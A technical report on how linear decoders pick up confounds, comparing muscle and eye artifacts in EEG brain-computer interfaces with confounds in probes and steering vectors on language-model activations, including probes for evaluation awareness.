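# When probes on language-model activations decode confounds: controls from brain-computer interface research

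## What brain decoders and language-model probes read

A decoder is a statistical model that predicts a label from a system's recorded internal activity. In a brain-computer interface (BCI), the system is a person's brain, and the label might be the direction in which the person wants a cursor to move. In research on large language models, the system is an artificial neural network, and the label might be whether the sentence it is processing is true. Language-model researchers call the decoder a probe. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s and dates its arrival in research on artificial networks to about 2016.

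Brain decoders and language-model probes are both scored on how well they predict labels, so both can score well by using anything in the recording that correlates with the label. BCI researchers ran into this problem when muscle and eye activity was mistaken for brain activity, and they developed controls for it. Whether those controls work on a language model depends on how similar the two kinds of recording are.

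### From the scalp to a cursor

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. The voltages come from currents in the neurons of the cortex, and the skull and scalp weaken them so much that only the synchronized activity of large numbers of neurons reaches the electrodes, as *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* (2011) explains. The signal at the scalp is roughly 5 to 300 microvolts, according to *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes*, and much of it is rhythmic. The two rhythms that matter most here are mu, at 8–12 cycles per second (Hz), and beta, at about 18–25 Hz, both found over the part of the cortex that deals with movement and touch. People can learn to strengthen or weaken either one without moving.

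Nicolas-Alonso and Gomez-Gil (2012), in *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review*, divide the work of a BCI into five stages: recording the signal, cleaning it up, extracting features, classifying them, and passing the resulting command to a computer or a wheelchair. The last few stages can be very simple. In the system that McFarland, Sarnacki and colleagues (2004), in *Brain-computer interface (BCI) operation*, describe, a cursor crosses the screen at a fixed speed while the user tries to steer it up or down into a target. Ten times a second the software takes the last 200 milliseconds of signal from one or two sites over the sensorimotor cortex, measures its amplitude S in a band 3 Hz wide, and moves the cursor vertically by

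ΔV = b(S − a)

Here a is the user's average amplitude over recent trials, and b sets how far the cursor moves for a given difference from that average. Other BCIs learn their weights from data. For instance, the one in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* uses a linear classifier to distinguish imagined left-hand movements from imagined right-hand movements. In both cases, the formula receives only voltages, which don't indicate their source.

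Muscles produce voltages too, and the tissues of the head conduct them to the same electrodes. Muthukumaraswamy (2013), in *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, reports that muscle activity can reach about 100 microvolts at electrodes near the temples, where fast brain rhythms (above 30 Hz) can measure less than one. The difference is smaller for the slower rhythms that most BCIs use, but activity from the muscle that wrinkles the brow begins at around 15 Hz and so covers the whole beta band. Moving the electrodes away from the face doesn't remove all of this activity. Muthukumaraswamy describes experiments in which researchers compared ordinary EEG recordings with recordings from people completely paralyzed by a curare-like drug. The comparison showed muscle activity even at electrodes near the center of the head, and at 40 Hz the ordinary recordings had about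 five times as much power.

The eyes are a separate source. The cornea is electrically positive relative to the retina, so every turn of the eyeball shifts the voltage on the scalp, and in a blink the eyelid slides over the charged cornea and connects it to the forehead, a mechanism that *Combining EEG and eye tracking* sets out. People blink 12 to 18 times a minute, according to Ronca, Capotorto and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, which is too often to discard every affected stretch, and the resulting spikes fall mostly between 3 and 15 Hz, on top of the mu rhythm. Ronca and colleagues write the recording at electrode i and moment n as a sum:

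recorded_i(n) = EEG_i(n) + β_i · artifact(n)

In this field, an artifact is any part of the signal that does not come from the brain. The weight β_i measures how strongly the artifact reaches electrode i. For eye activity, this weight is largest at the front of the head.

### From text to a probe score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

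Suppose someone wants a probe that tells whether a prompt is a test of the model or a real request. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives a typical recipe. Collect prompts of both kinds and label them. Run each one through the model and save the activation of the last token at a chosen layer, since the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. Rescale the coordinates to a common spread, then fit a logistic regression, which finds one weight per coordinate such that the weighted sum separates the two classes. The language model itself does not change at any point. In the notation of Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, an activation h gets the score

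s(h) = w · z(h) + b

where z(h) is the rescaled activation, w holds the weights and b is an offset. There is also a way to get w with no fitting at all: average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other. This is the difference of means.

Researchers test a probe on examples they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the probe labels correctly. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

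The difference of means can also be used to steer the model. If v is the difference and α a number, one can replace h with h + αv while the model is running and see whether its output shifts toward the class that v points to. A direction used like this is called a steering vector, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites work that uses probe directions for both measuring and steering. What the direction captures depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasted 16 pairs of prompts, each posing the same task once as a user's request for help and once with a mention of a test or benchmark. It matched the prompts in each pair for style, length and topic so that those would cancel. The words that mention the test cannot cancel, though, so a direction built this way could respond to the word "benchmark" as easily as to the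 idea of being tested.

### What makes something a confound

A confound is a variable distinct from the target concept (what the decoder is supposed to read) but correlated with that concept's label in the data. Klein calls this a "nuisance."

A BCI user might tense the forehead whenever the target is at the top of the screen. The muscle activity raises S, the cursor moves up, and the hit counts as brain control. Two of McFarland and colleagues' seven users seem to have begun this way. Similarly, a probe's training data might use multiple-choice questions as the tests and chat as the real requests, so that layout alone separates the two. Devbunova's probe labeled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after another language model had rewritten them in benchmark format.

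A signal is a confound only relative to what a decoder is meant to read. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a commercial headband whose users move a pointer up and down by tensing and relaxing the forehead, and sideways with their eyes. Muscle activity is the intended control signal, which is fine for someone who just needs a pointer. It would matter a great deal in the stroke rehabilitation that McDermott, Raggam and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Artifacts in EEG-Based BCI Therapies*, where the program has to respond to a particular brain state. They also point out that movement artifacts, unlike random noise, vary with the movement, so they may be more useful to a classifier than brain activity. Because a confound can raise a decoder's score, where random noise would lower it, a high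 score doesn't rule out a confound.

### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe by Bürger and colleagues that classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They take such results to show that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. They may well be right, but the accuracy shows only that a decoder can predict the label from the activations, which leaves two other questions open.

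One question is whether the thing decoded is the target concept. An example from Klein shows why accuracy cannot settle this. Let T be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for a confound. Compare a score equal to T with a score equal to T + 0.5N. Under the second formula, positive examples score 1 or 1.5 and negative ones score 0 or 0.5, so every positive still ranks above every negative. Both scores have a perfect AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when the confound changes and the target does not. This case is milder than the forehead case because the second score does track the target, along with the confound. To detect the confound's effect, one has to hold the target fixed and vary the confound.

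Decoding a property also leaves open whether the system uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. To get evidence that a system uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the system. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this. They found a property's direction with a linear probe, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

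A model can use the direction a probe finds even if that direction doesn't encode what the probe was meant to detect. For example, a model presumably uses multiple-choice layout, if only to answer with a letter. If a probe for "this is a test" had learned to detect that layout instead, intervening on its direction could have a large effect on the model's behavior without showing that the model represents being tested. Conversely, a probe could detect truth and nothing else, but from a layer whose information about truth no later layer uses.

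### How far the two kinds of recording are alike

Brain decoding and language-model probing use the same kind of decoder. Neuroscientists have long used multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a linear classifier predicts what a person is seeing or thinking about from a brain scan divided into small cubes, or voxels. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probing "essentially equivalent" to it. Ivanova and colleagues give a single definition for both, in which researchers present a set of stimuli, record the activity X, and learn a mapping between X and features Y defined independently of the system. The definition also allows a mapping from features to activity, which neuroscientists call encoding. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) applies encoding to language models. Anything that follows from the mathematics of linear decoders alone therefore holds equally for voxels, electrodes and activations.

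The artifacts that confound EEG start outside the brain and add to the signal on its way to the electrode, so researchers can put extra sensors at their source. McDermott and colleagues taped seven pairs of electrodes to their patients' arms and necks to record muscle activity during the EEG. *Removal of Artifacts from EEG Signals* explains that electrodes beside the eyes also pick up some brain activity, so subtracting their signal removes a little of the brain signal too. Still, the EEG contains a brain signal that researchers could in principle recover.

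Language-model activations have no such outside source of contamination. Multiple-choice layout, for example, is a property of the input text, and the network represents it in the same vectors that may carry the target concept, so there is no uncontaminated activation to recover. Removing the layout information may give an activation that the model would never produce.

Some of a BCI's confounds are themselves brain activity, which weakens the contrast with language models. McFarland and colleagues suggest that a struggling user's tense forehead may be a sign of frustration, and that frustration can also change the EEG generally by increasing arousal. A sensor on the forehead could not isolate this change in the EEG. It is the closest BCI equivalent to a language model's confounds, and the artifact controls were not designed to handle it.

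A further difference concerns the target. A recording of the forehead muscles need not contain anything about an imagined hand movement. But in a language model the target concept is usually a function of the very text that contains the confound. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, draws on a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot add information to it. Activations are computed from the text, so they hold no more information about the target than the text does, and a sufficiently powerful reader of the text alone could always match the probe. Neuroscientists know a version of this as "decoding from the retina". With a strong enough decoder one could identify objects from the retina's activity, Ivanova and colleagues note, and it would not mean that the retina recognizes objects. What a probe can show is that the network has worked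 the information into a form that a simple readout can reach. (The "usually" matters. "What is the capital of Peru?" reads the same whether a tester or a schoolchild typed it, and when the text does not determine the label, neither do the activations.)

Language-model researchers have far better access to what they study than brain researchers do. A typical voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas every activation of an open model is available exactly, along with every character of the input. Language-model researchers can also repeat a recording with one thing changed. McFarland and colleagues asked their users to relax their faces, but by the next trial each user's brain was at a different point in learning the task. A language model can process a prompt and an edited copy with identical weights, so any difference between the two sets of activations, beyond rounding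 error, comes from the edit. Klein, for example, changes "Would recommend" to "I would recommend", which adds a first-person reference to a product review and should not change its opinion. The difficulty is in writing edits that change only one thing. Klein had two language models recheck edits that added or removed a negation and had already passed one check. The models classified 12% to 22% of these edits as also changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as breaking the sentence.

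## Theory: why a linear decoder uses a confound and why its weights do not reveal it

Klein's second score, T + 0.5N, has an AUROC of 1, and so does any score T + αN with α between 0 and 1, even though such a score changes when only the confound N changes.

When α is above 1, the confound counts for more than the target and starts to lower the AUROC, but only slightly if T and N usually agree. Suppose they agree in 90% of positive examples and 90% of negative ones. A positive example then ranks below a negative one only if the positive lacks the confound and the negative has it. This happens in 1 pair out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.99. Even a score equal to N, with no contribution from the target, reaches 0.90 if ties count as half. So on correlated data, a high AUROC puts almost no limit on how much of the score comes from the confound.

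The remedy is to hold the target fixed while varying the confound. Klein takes this approach from the theory of psychological testing and calls the resulting evidence "discriminant". Collecting this evidence requires labels for the confound or specially edited inputs. It would be much more convenient to find out what the decoder uses by looking at its weights.

### Filters and patterns

A linear decoder has one weight for each electrode or coordinate, but the size of a weight does not reliably show how much of the signal that channel carries. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a good decoder may need a large weight on a channel that carries none of the signal and may put a small weight on a channel that carries a lot of it. The weight on an electrode near the temples is therefore not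 a reliable sign of whether the decoder reads muscle activity.

Their simplest example has two channels:

x₁ = s + c

x₂ = c

Here x₁ = s + c and x₂ = c, where s is the signal of interest and c is something uncorrelated with s, such as the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts x₂ from x₁, which leaves exactly s. Its weights are (1, −1), so x₂ gets as large a weight as x₁ even though it contains no signal, because it is used to remove the heartbeat from x₁. If c were muscle activity, a decoder that cancels muscle activity and a decoder that relies on it could both have a large weight on x₂.

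Haufe and colleagues distinguish the filter from the pattern. The filter w is the set of weights that extracts an estimate ŝ of the signal from the recording x, so that ŝ = wᵀx. The pattern a describes how the extracted signal shows up in the channels:

x = a ŝ + ε

where ε is everything else. They prove that if ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, each filter has exactly one pattern. For a single decoder it is

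a = Σₓ w / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Put differently, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the two-channel example, Σₓw has the entries Var(s) + Var(c) − Var(c) = Var(s) for x₁ and Var(c) − Var(c) = 0 for x₂. Dividing by Var(s) gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

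A channel with no information about the class can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and x₂ has one of 0.04, which is just sampling error. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding x₂ to x₁ cancels some of it. The optimal classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

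Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 recordings with 64 channels on a square grid. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% a single distractor and 30% noise. The weights of an unregularized classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalizing large weights raised the correlation to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65. The patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of at least 0.96. All the classifiers had large weights in a corner of the grid that the distractor reached and the signal did not. These weights recurred across the simulated recordings, so they would have passed a significance test.

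On a real EEG recording from a person resting in a parked car, the patterns also made physical sense. A single current source inside a model head could account for each of the five patterns examined, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the predicted and computed patterns. For the filters, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.56. Patterns are useful for finding artifacts because the electrodes have known positions. For example, a decoder that depends on blinks should have a pattern that is largest at the front of the head, whatever its weights are.

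### The same formula on a probe

The formula uses only covariances, so it applies to activations as well as voltages. With two classes, the pattern has a familiar form. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, work it out for the linear discriminant, a classifier that adjusts the difference of means for how much, and in which directions, activations vary within each class. Writing Δμ for the difference of means and Σ_W for the covariance within classes, the filter is

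w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

and multiplying it by the full covariance of the activations gives back Δμ, up to a scale factor. The pattern of a discriminant is therefore the difference of means.

For probes fitted in other ways this is only approximate, but the approximation seems to be very good. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the directions for 150 probes on 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models. The median cosine between the probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

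A difference-of-means probe therefore uses a pattern as a filter, and steering with a logistic regression's weights does the reverse. Whether either does any harm depends on what else varies in the data.

In the two-channel example, the heartbeat is uncorrelated with the signal, so it is not a confound in this report's sense. The lack of correlation matters when Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive a concept's pattern in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They model the activation as the sum of that concept, another concept and noise. For the difference of means to recover the concept's own direction, they have to assume that the concept varies independently of the other concept and the noise in the data used for the estimate, and a confound violates this assumption by definition.

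### A worked example with a confound

Let the target T and the confound N each be +1 or −1, and let them agree in 90% of examples. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates,

h = (T, 2N) + noise

with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1 on each. The confound is thus twice as large in the activations as the target.

When T = 1, the average of N is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average activation is (1, 1.6). When T = −1, the average activation is (−1, −1.6). The difference of means is (2, 3.2).

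We get the linear discriminant by dividing each entry by the variance of that coordinate within a class, which works because the two coordinates are uncorrelated once T is fixed. On the target coordinate only the noise varies, so the variance is 1. On the confound coordinate N varies as well, so the variance is 4 × (1 − 0.8²) + 1 = 2.44. The discriminant is (2, 3.2/2.44), or about (2, 1.31).

Now flip N from −1 to 1 and leave T alone. The activation moves by (0, 4), which raises the difference-of-means score by 3.2 × 4 = 12.8. Flipping T instead moves the activation by (2, 0) and raises the score by 2 × 2 = 4. The confound therefore moves this score 3.2 times as far as the target does. For the discriminant the two shifts are about 5.2 and 4, a ratio of 1.3. Here is how the two compare with a probe that uses the target coordinate alone:

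| Probe direction | Accuracy, all examples | Accuracy where T and N disagree | Shift from flipping N ÷ shift from flipping T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target coordinate only (1, 0) | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Linear discriminant (2, 1.31) | 92% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Difference of means (2, 3.2) | 90% | 12% | 3.2 |

The clean probe has the lowest accuracy of the three on data like the training data. A researcher who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the discriminant, which would be the right choice if the only goal were to predict the label on more data of the same kind. The confound is a second, noisy measurement of T, so a decoder trained to predict T can use it to improve accuracy on such data.

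The discriminant's weights are also misleading. The target coordinate has the larger weight (2 against 1.31), yet flipping the confound changes the score more than flipping the target does. Rescaling both coordinates to a common spread before fitting, as many probing recipes do, makes the weights nearly equal (2.83 and 2.93). In this example we know which coordinate belongs to which variable, but in a real activation both variables may be spread over thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

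Computing the pattern makes matters worse here because it turns the discriminant back into the difference of means, where the confound has a larger share. Haufe and colleagues describe the equivalent case in EEG, in which an artifact with a large amplitude and a small correlation with the label can dominate the pattern. They say this is technically not a wrong result, since the artifact's channels do vary with the label. They suggest looking at each channel's correlation with the label, which removes the effect of amplitude. That helps when the artifact's correlation is weak, but in the worked example the two correlations are 0.71 and 0.72, so it would not help.

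Amplitude has such a strong effect because, as Fel and colleagues show, among unit-length directions the difference of means maximizes the product of the squared correlation with the label and the variance of the activations along the direction. The discriminant maximizes only the correlation. If the confound were four times as large as the target, flipping N would move the difference-of-means score 12.8 times as far as flipping T, but the discriminant's score only 1.9 times as far.

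If T and N agreed in only half of the examples, N would average zero in both classes, and both directions would become (2, 0). Balancing the training data would therefore solve the problem in this example, but not in every case, because the target and confound directions are not always at right angles. Klein simulated activations with 256 coordinates, adding one direction for the target and another for the confound. When the two directions were at right angles, flipping the confound barely moved the scores if T and N were uncorrelated in training, but moved them by about three-quarters of the gap between the classes if T and N agreed 90% of the time. Klein then kept T and N uncorrelated and turned the two directions toward each other. The sensitivity to the confound rose by 0.83 to 0.87 of the gap, while the AUROC of the ordinary probes changed by at most 0.03.

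Suppose flipping either the target or the confound moves the activation by 2, as in the target coordinate above, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8. On balanced data, the difference of means points along the target's direction, so flipping the confound moves the score 0.8 times as far as flipping the target. The discriminant can lower this ratio by turning away from the confound's direction, but this loses some of the target signal, so it turns further when the confound's effect is larger relative to the noise. With a noise variance of 1 on each coordinate, the ratio is 0.59, and with a variance of 0.1 it is 0.17.

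### What each direction would do as a steering vector

Steering adds a direction to the activation, so we compare that direction with the change that really flipping T or N would cause. In the worked example, a full flip of T is (2, 0) and a full flip of N is (0, 4). Adding the difference of means, (2, 3.2), therefore flips T and moves N by 0.8 of a flip, which equals the correlation between T and N. In general, when two balanced variables have additive effects on the activation, adding the difference of means moves the confound by a fraction of a flip equal to its correlation with the target. Adding the discriminant, (2, 1.31), flips T and moves N by about a third of a flip.

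If the model's behavior changed after either intervention, the change could therefore be due to N alone.

The discriminant is not generally the cleaner steering vector, because adding it can also change the confound. In the two-channel recording, adding the filter (1, −1) changes the channels to s + c + 1 and c − 1, which is what they would be if s had risen by 2 and c, the heartbeat, had fallen by 1. Steering with the filter therefore disturbs the heartbeat it was meant to remove. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves c unchanged.

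Steering along the pattern therefore also changes whatever is correlated with the target in the data, and steering along the filter also changes whatever the filter has to cancel. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to the difference of means steer three language models more strongly toward truthfulness and positive sentiment. This is a good reason to prefer the difference of means when the aim is a strong effect, but the strength of the effect does not show which variable produced it.

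### When the probe does not need the confound

In the worked example, the probe gained accuracy by using the confound. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even under very favorable conditions, a probe can use a confound when the target's own features would be good enough without it.

Suppose that the activation divides neatly into coordinates that depend on the target concept and coordinates that depend on something else, and that a linear classifier could label every training example correctly from the target's coordinates alone. The classifier is trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training examples. Among classifiers that use only the target's coordinates, one has the largest margin, and the examples closest to its boundary are the margin points.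 If the other coordinates can also separate the two classes among the margin points, the classifier with the largest margin overall gives those coordinates some weight.

The proof works by tilting the clean boundary slightly toward the other coordinates, which moves every margin point farther from the boundary. The remaining examples were already farther away than the margin points, so a small enough tilt does not bring any of them too close. The tilted classifier therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so training would not converge to the clean one.

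A linear classifier that maximizes the margin can use a second coordinate even when it could separate the classes using only the target's coordinate. In one example, the target's coordinate comes first, the positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The target's coordinate alone labels all four correctly with a margin of 1, but weighting both coordinates equally gives the largest possible margin, about 1.41. With those equal weights, changing (1, 1) to (1, −1) moves the example exactly onto the boundary.

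The other coordinate is uncorrelated with the label across these four examples, because it is 1 for one positive and one negative example and −1 for the other two. It correlates with the label only among the two examples nearest the boundary. Balancing a confound across the whole training set therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore it, since the easy examples can offset the correlation among the hard ones. The difference of means, the worse of the two fitted directions in the earlier example, is (4, 0) here and ignores the other coordinate.

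Two of the theorem's assumptions, the neat division of coordinates and perfect separability, favor a clean probe, yet the probe still uses the other coordinates. The remaining assumptions limit where the result applies. Requiring a fixed language model with activations centered at zero is not very restrictive for probing, but the probe must also maximize the margin. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely, but practical probes usually penalize large weights or stop early, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. It also does not cover the difference of means. Finally, the theorem establishes only that the weight on the other coordinates is not zero, so that weight could be negligible.

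The condition on the margin points may be easy to meet in a language model. An activation has thousands of coordinates, and in a space that large a linear classifier can separate almost any few hundred points, whatever their labels. Some of a probe's weight may therefore reflect chance features of the training sample, even without a confound. This would be consistent with another finding in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which fitted each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data. The median cosine between the two least similar sets of weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means.

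Kumar and colleagues focused mainly on concept removal, where researchers delete the direction a probe has found in order to delete the concept. If the probe also puts weight on other features, the deletion damages those too.

### Patterns in machine learning

Haufe and colleagues' distinction first reached machine learning through work by Kindermans and colleagues in 2018 on explaining individual predictions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied it to concept activation vectors, which are directions that represent a concept inside a neural network. Researchers usually take these vectors from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues instead regress each coordinate of the activations on the concept label. With two classes, this again gives the difference of means.

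They tested these pattern-based vectors on image classifiers, where they could insert a concept into a picture and record how the activations changed. They stamped a time on some skin-cancer photographs, brightened hand X-rays, and changed a body part on synthetic birds. For all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern-based vector was closer to the recorded change than the linear classifier's weights were. The weights were better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the activations first, a step researchers often omit, brought the weights closer to the recorded change, but the pattern-based vector was still closer.

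The better direction improved two applications. One is a test of whether a network's output depends on a concept. It measures the share of pictures for which a small step along the concept vector raises the score of a class. In the bird dataset, a single body part defines each class, so the networks had to depend on that part. The test showed the highest possible dependence in all three networks with the pattern-based vectors, but in only one with the classifier weights.

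The other application is retraining a network so that it stops using a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG16 with a penalty on its dependence on the timestamp direction. The share of the network's decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% when the pattern-based vector supplied that direction, but no lower than 54% with any of the classifier weights. In a ResNet-18, accuracy on pictures that all carried the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based vector, but to at most 60% with classifier weights. Retraining with the pattern-based vector also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%, a drop that the classifier weights mostly avoided.

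On the X-rays, ResNet-18 did better with the weights of a logistic regression (74%) than with the pattern-based vector (67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction, which is the weakness from the worked example. They leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

Language-model researchers now cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason to use the difference of means for interventions. This is mathematically justified if the concept varies independently of everything else in the averaged data. Fel and colleagues try to meet this condition for an image model by showing the same 64 birds on both land and water and averaging the differences between the two versions. Without such pairs, a pattern can combine the target with its confounds, which is harder to notice in a language model than in EEG. An EEG researcher who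 sees a pattern concentrated over the forehead knows to suspect the eyes and the brow muscles. The coordinates of an activation have no such positions, so the pattern of a probe that responds to multiple-choice layout is a list of several thousand numbers with no comparable clue to the confound.

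## Reports of brain decoders driven by muscles and eyes

### Two users with the same score

In the first session of McFarland and colleagues' cursor experiment, users D and G each hit 68% of their targets, when chance was 50%. By the tenth session, D hit 96% and G hit 48%. D had learned to control a brain rhythm, but G apparently never did and seems to have moved the cursor at first with the forehead muscles.

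Nobody could have told the two apart from their first scores, but they differed in a set of recordings that were not used to move the cursor. The computer stored the signals from all 64 scalp electrodes, so the researchers could check afterwards where on the head, and at which frequencies, activity followed the target. They measured this with r², the share of the variance in a signal's amplitude that the target's position (top or bottom) accounts for.

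| User | Accuracy, session 1 | Accuracy, session 10 | Where activity followed the target, session 1 | Where it did so, session 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 100% | Sensorimotor cortex | Sensorimotor cortex |
| B | 93% | 97% | Sensorimotor cortex | Sensorimotor cortex |
| C | 81% | 93% | Sensorimotor cortex | Sensorimotor cortex |
| D | 68% | 96% | Diffuse, strongest near the forehead | Sensorimotor cortex |
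| E | 59% | 80% | Diffuse, strongest near the forehead | Sensorimotor cortex |
| F | 78% | 58% | Diffuse and weak | Almost nowhere |
| G | 68% | 48% | Diffuse and weak | Almost nowhere |

(Users A to C moved to a three-target task after two or three sessions, so their later scores come from their last two-target session.) Going by accuracy, F was a more promising beginner than D or E, and nearly as good as C.

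The users' frequency spectra also differed. In user A, r² had narrow peaks in the mu and beta bands over the sensorimotor cortex and was close to zero on the forehead. In user G, it was spread over a broad range of frequencies at both locations in the first and tenth sessions. User D's spectra resembled G's at first but A's by the end.

However, muscle activity can show up in a recording without moving the cursor. McFarland and colleagues split the third session into hits and misses. In D and E, muscle activity followed the target mainly on misses. r² doesn't show the direction of the relationship, but the cursor went the wrong way on misses, so muscle activity probably pushed it that way. In F and G, muscle activity was at least as strong on hits. This fits with F and G steering with their muscles, and D and E tensing up because they were doing badly. It doesn't explain how D hit 68% of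 the targets in the first session, when there was no sign yet of focused control.

When the maps showed muscle activity, the researchers urged the user to relax. Muscle activity faded over the ten sessions in all four affected users, and users F and G lost their accuracy as it faded. That is roughly what one would expect if their accuracy had come from muscle activity, although there was no comparison group that wasn't told to relax.

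### What muscle activity looks like on the scalp

To find out what muscle activity looks like on a scalp map, Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003), in *EMG contamination of EEG*, had 25 healthy adults produce it on purpose. The participants raised their eyebrows, which uses the frontalis muscle of the forehead, or clenched their jaws, which uses the temporalis at the side of the head. A cursor on a screen showed how hard they were contracting the muscle, and they had to keep the cursor inside a box. In the main experiment, the box marked a weak contraction, 15% of the way from relaxed to maximum.

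On average, the forehead muscle produced a peak at 20–30 Hz at the front of the scalp. The jaw muscle's activity was strongest at 40–80 Hz at the sides, with a smaller rise at about 20 Hz. The activity weakened and its peaks flattened toward the top of the head, but even the weak contraction was detectable near the top above 12 Hz, and in some people above 8 Hz, a range that includes the mu rhythm as well as beta.

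This gives two clues that a signal comes from muscle, its strength at the edge of the scalp and its broad range of frequencies, but neither is reliable by itself. Nearly every person had a sharp peak somewhere in the beta range, which a researcher looking at a single electrode could mistake for a brain rhythm. The averages are smooth partly because these peaks fall at different frequencies in different people. In 6 of the 25 people, the raw trace also resembled a beta rhythm, but Goncharova and colleagues could identify it as muscle because it was largest on the face and at the very front of the scalp. The location also varied. The forehead muscle's effect was greatest at the front edge in about two-thirds of people, but in a few people jaw clenching affected the 8–12 Hz range most strongly near the middle of the head. Goncharova and colleagues conclude that muscle contamination has no single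 characteristic map, and that checking a few electrodes or a few frequency bands is not enough.

McFarland and colleagues give the example of a BCI study that Lauer and colleagues published in 1999. The study used electrodes at the front of the head, where muscle activity is strongest. Lauer and colleagues retracted it in 2000, after fuller maps and spectra showed that muscle activity had misled them.

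A map can also show correctly where a signal comes from and still mislead about how the user produces it. In most of Goncharova and colleagues' participants, the real mu and beta rhythms over the middle of the head weakened when they raised their eyebrows. A user could in principle steer a cursor this way, and the r² map might well point to the sensorimotor cortex. *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* describes a system that relies on muscles by design. Letters flash on a screen, and the one the user looks at evokes the largest response in the visual cortex. The signal is genuine brain activity, but the user needs working eye muscles to choose a letter. The review calls such systems "dependent" BCIs and says they can still be useful.

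### Handwriting decoded from eye movements

The muscle cases date from the field's early years, but similar problems appear in much newer work. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to tell from EEG which letter a person is writing.

An early handwriting decoder, by Pei and Ouyang in 2021, distinguished ten characters with 94% accuracy. Participants wrote "HELLO, WORLD!" on a tablet, each character in its own box, and looked at the tablet as they wrote. Their eyes therefore moved from left to right across the phrase, and eye position alone was enough to identify most characters. The decoder used ten components, signals that a standard algorithm separates from the mixture at the electrodes. Ravishankar and colleagues found that one of the ten tracked horizontal eye movement. A decoder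 given only that component reached 85.6% accuracy.

By itself, this shows that the eyes would have been nearly enough, but not whether the original decoder relied on them. In a second test, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a decoder with the Ls from "HELLO" and tested it on the L from "WORLD". It did no better than chance, even though the hand makes the same strokes in both words. The decoder must have learned mainly where the letter was. The arm is also in a different place, so the failure doesn't show that the eyes were responsible, but together with the 85.6% it leaves little reason to think that the decoder was using the letter's shape.

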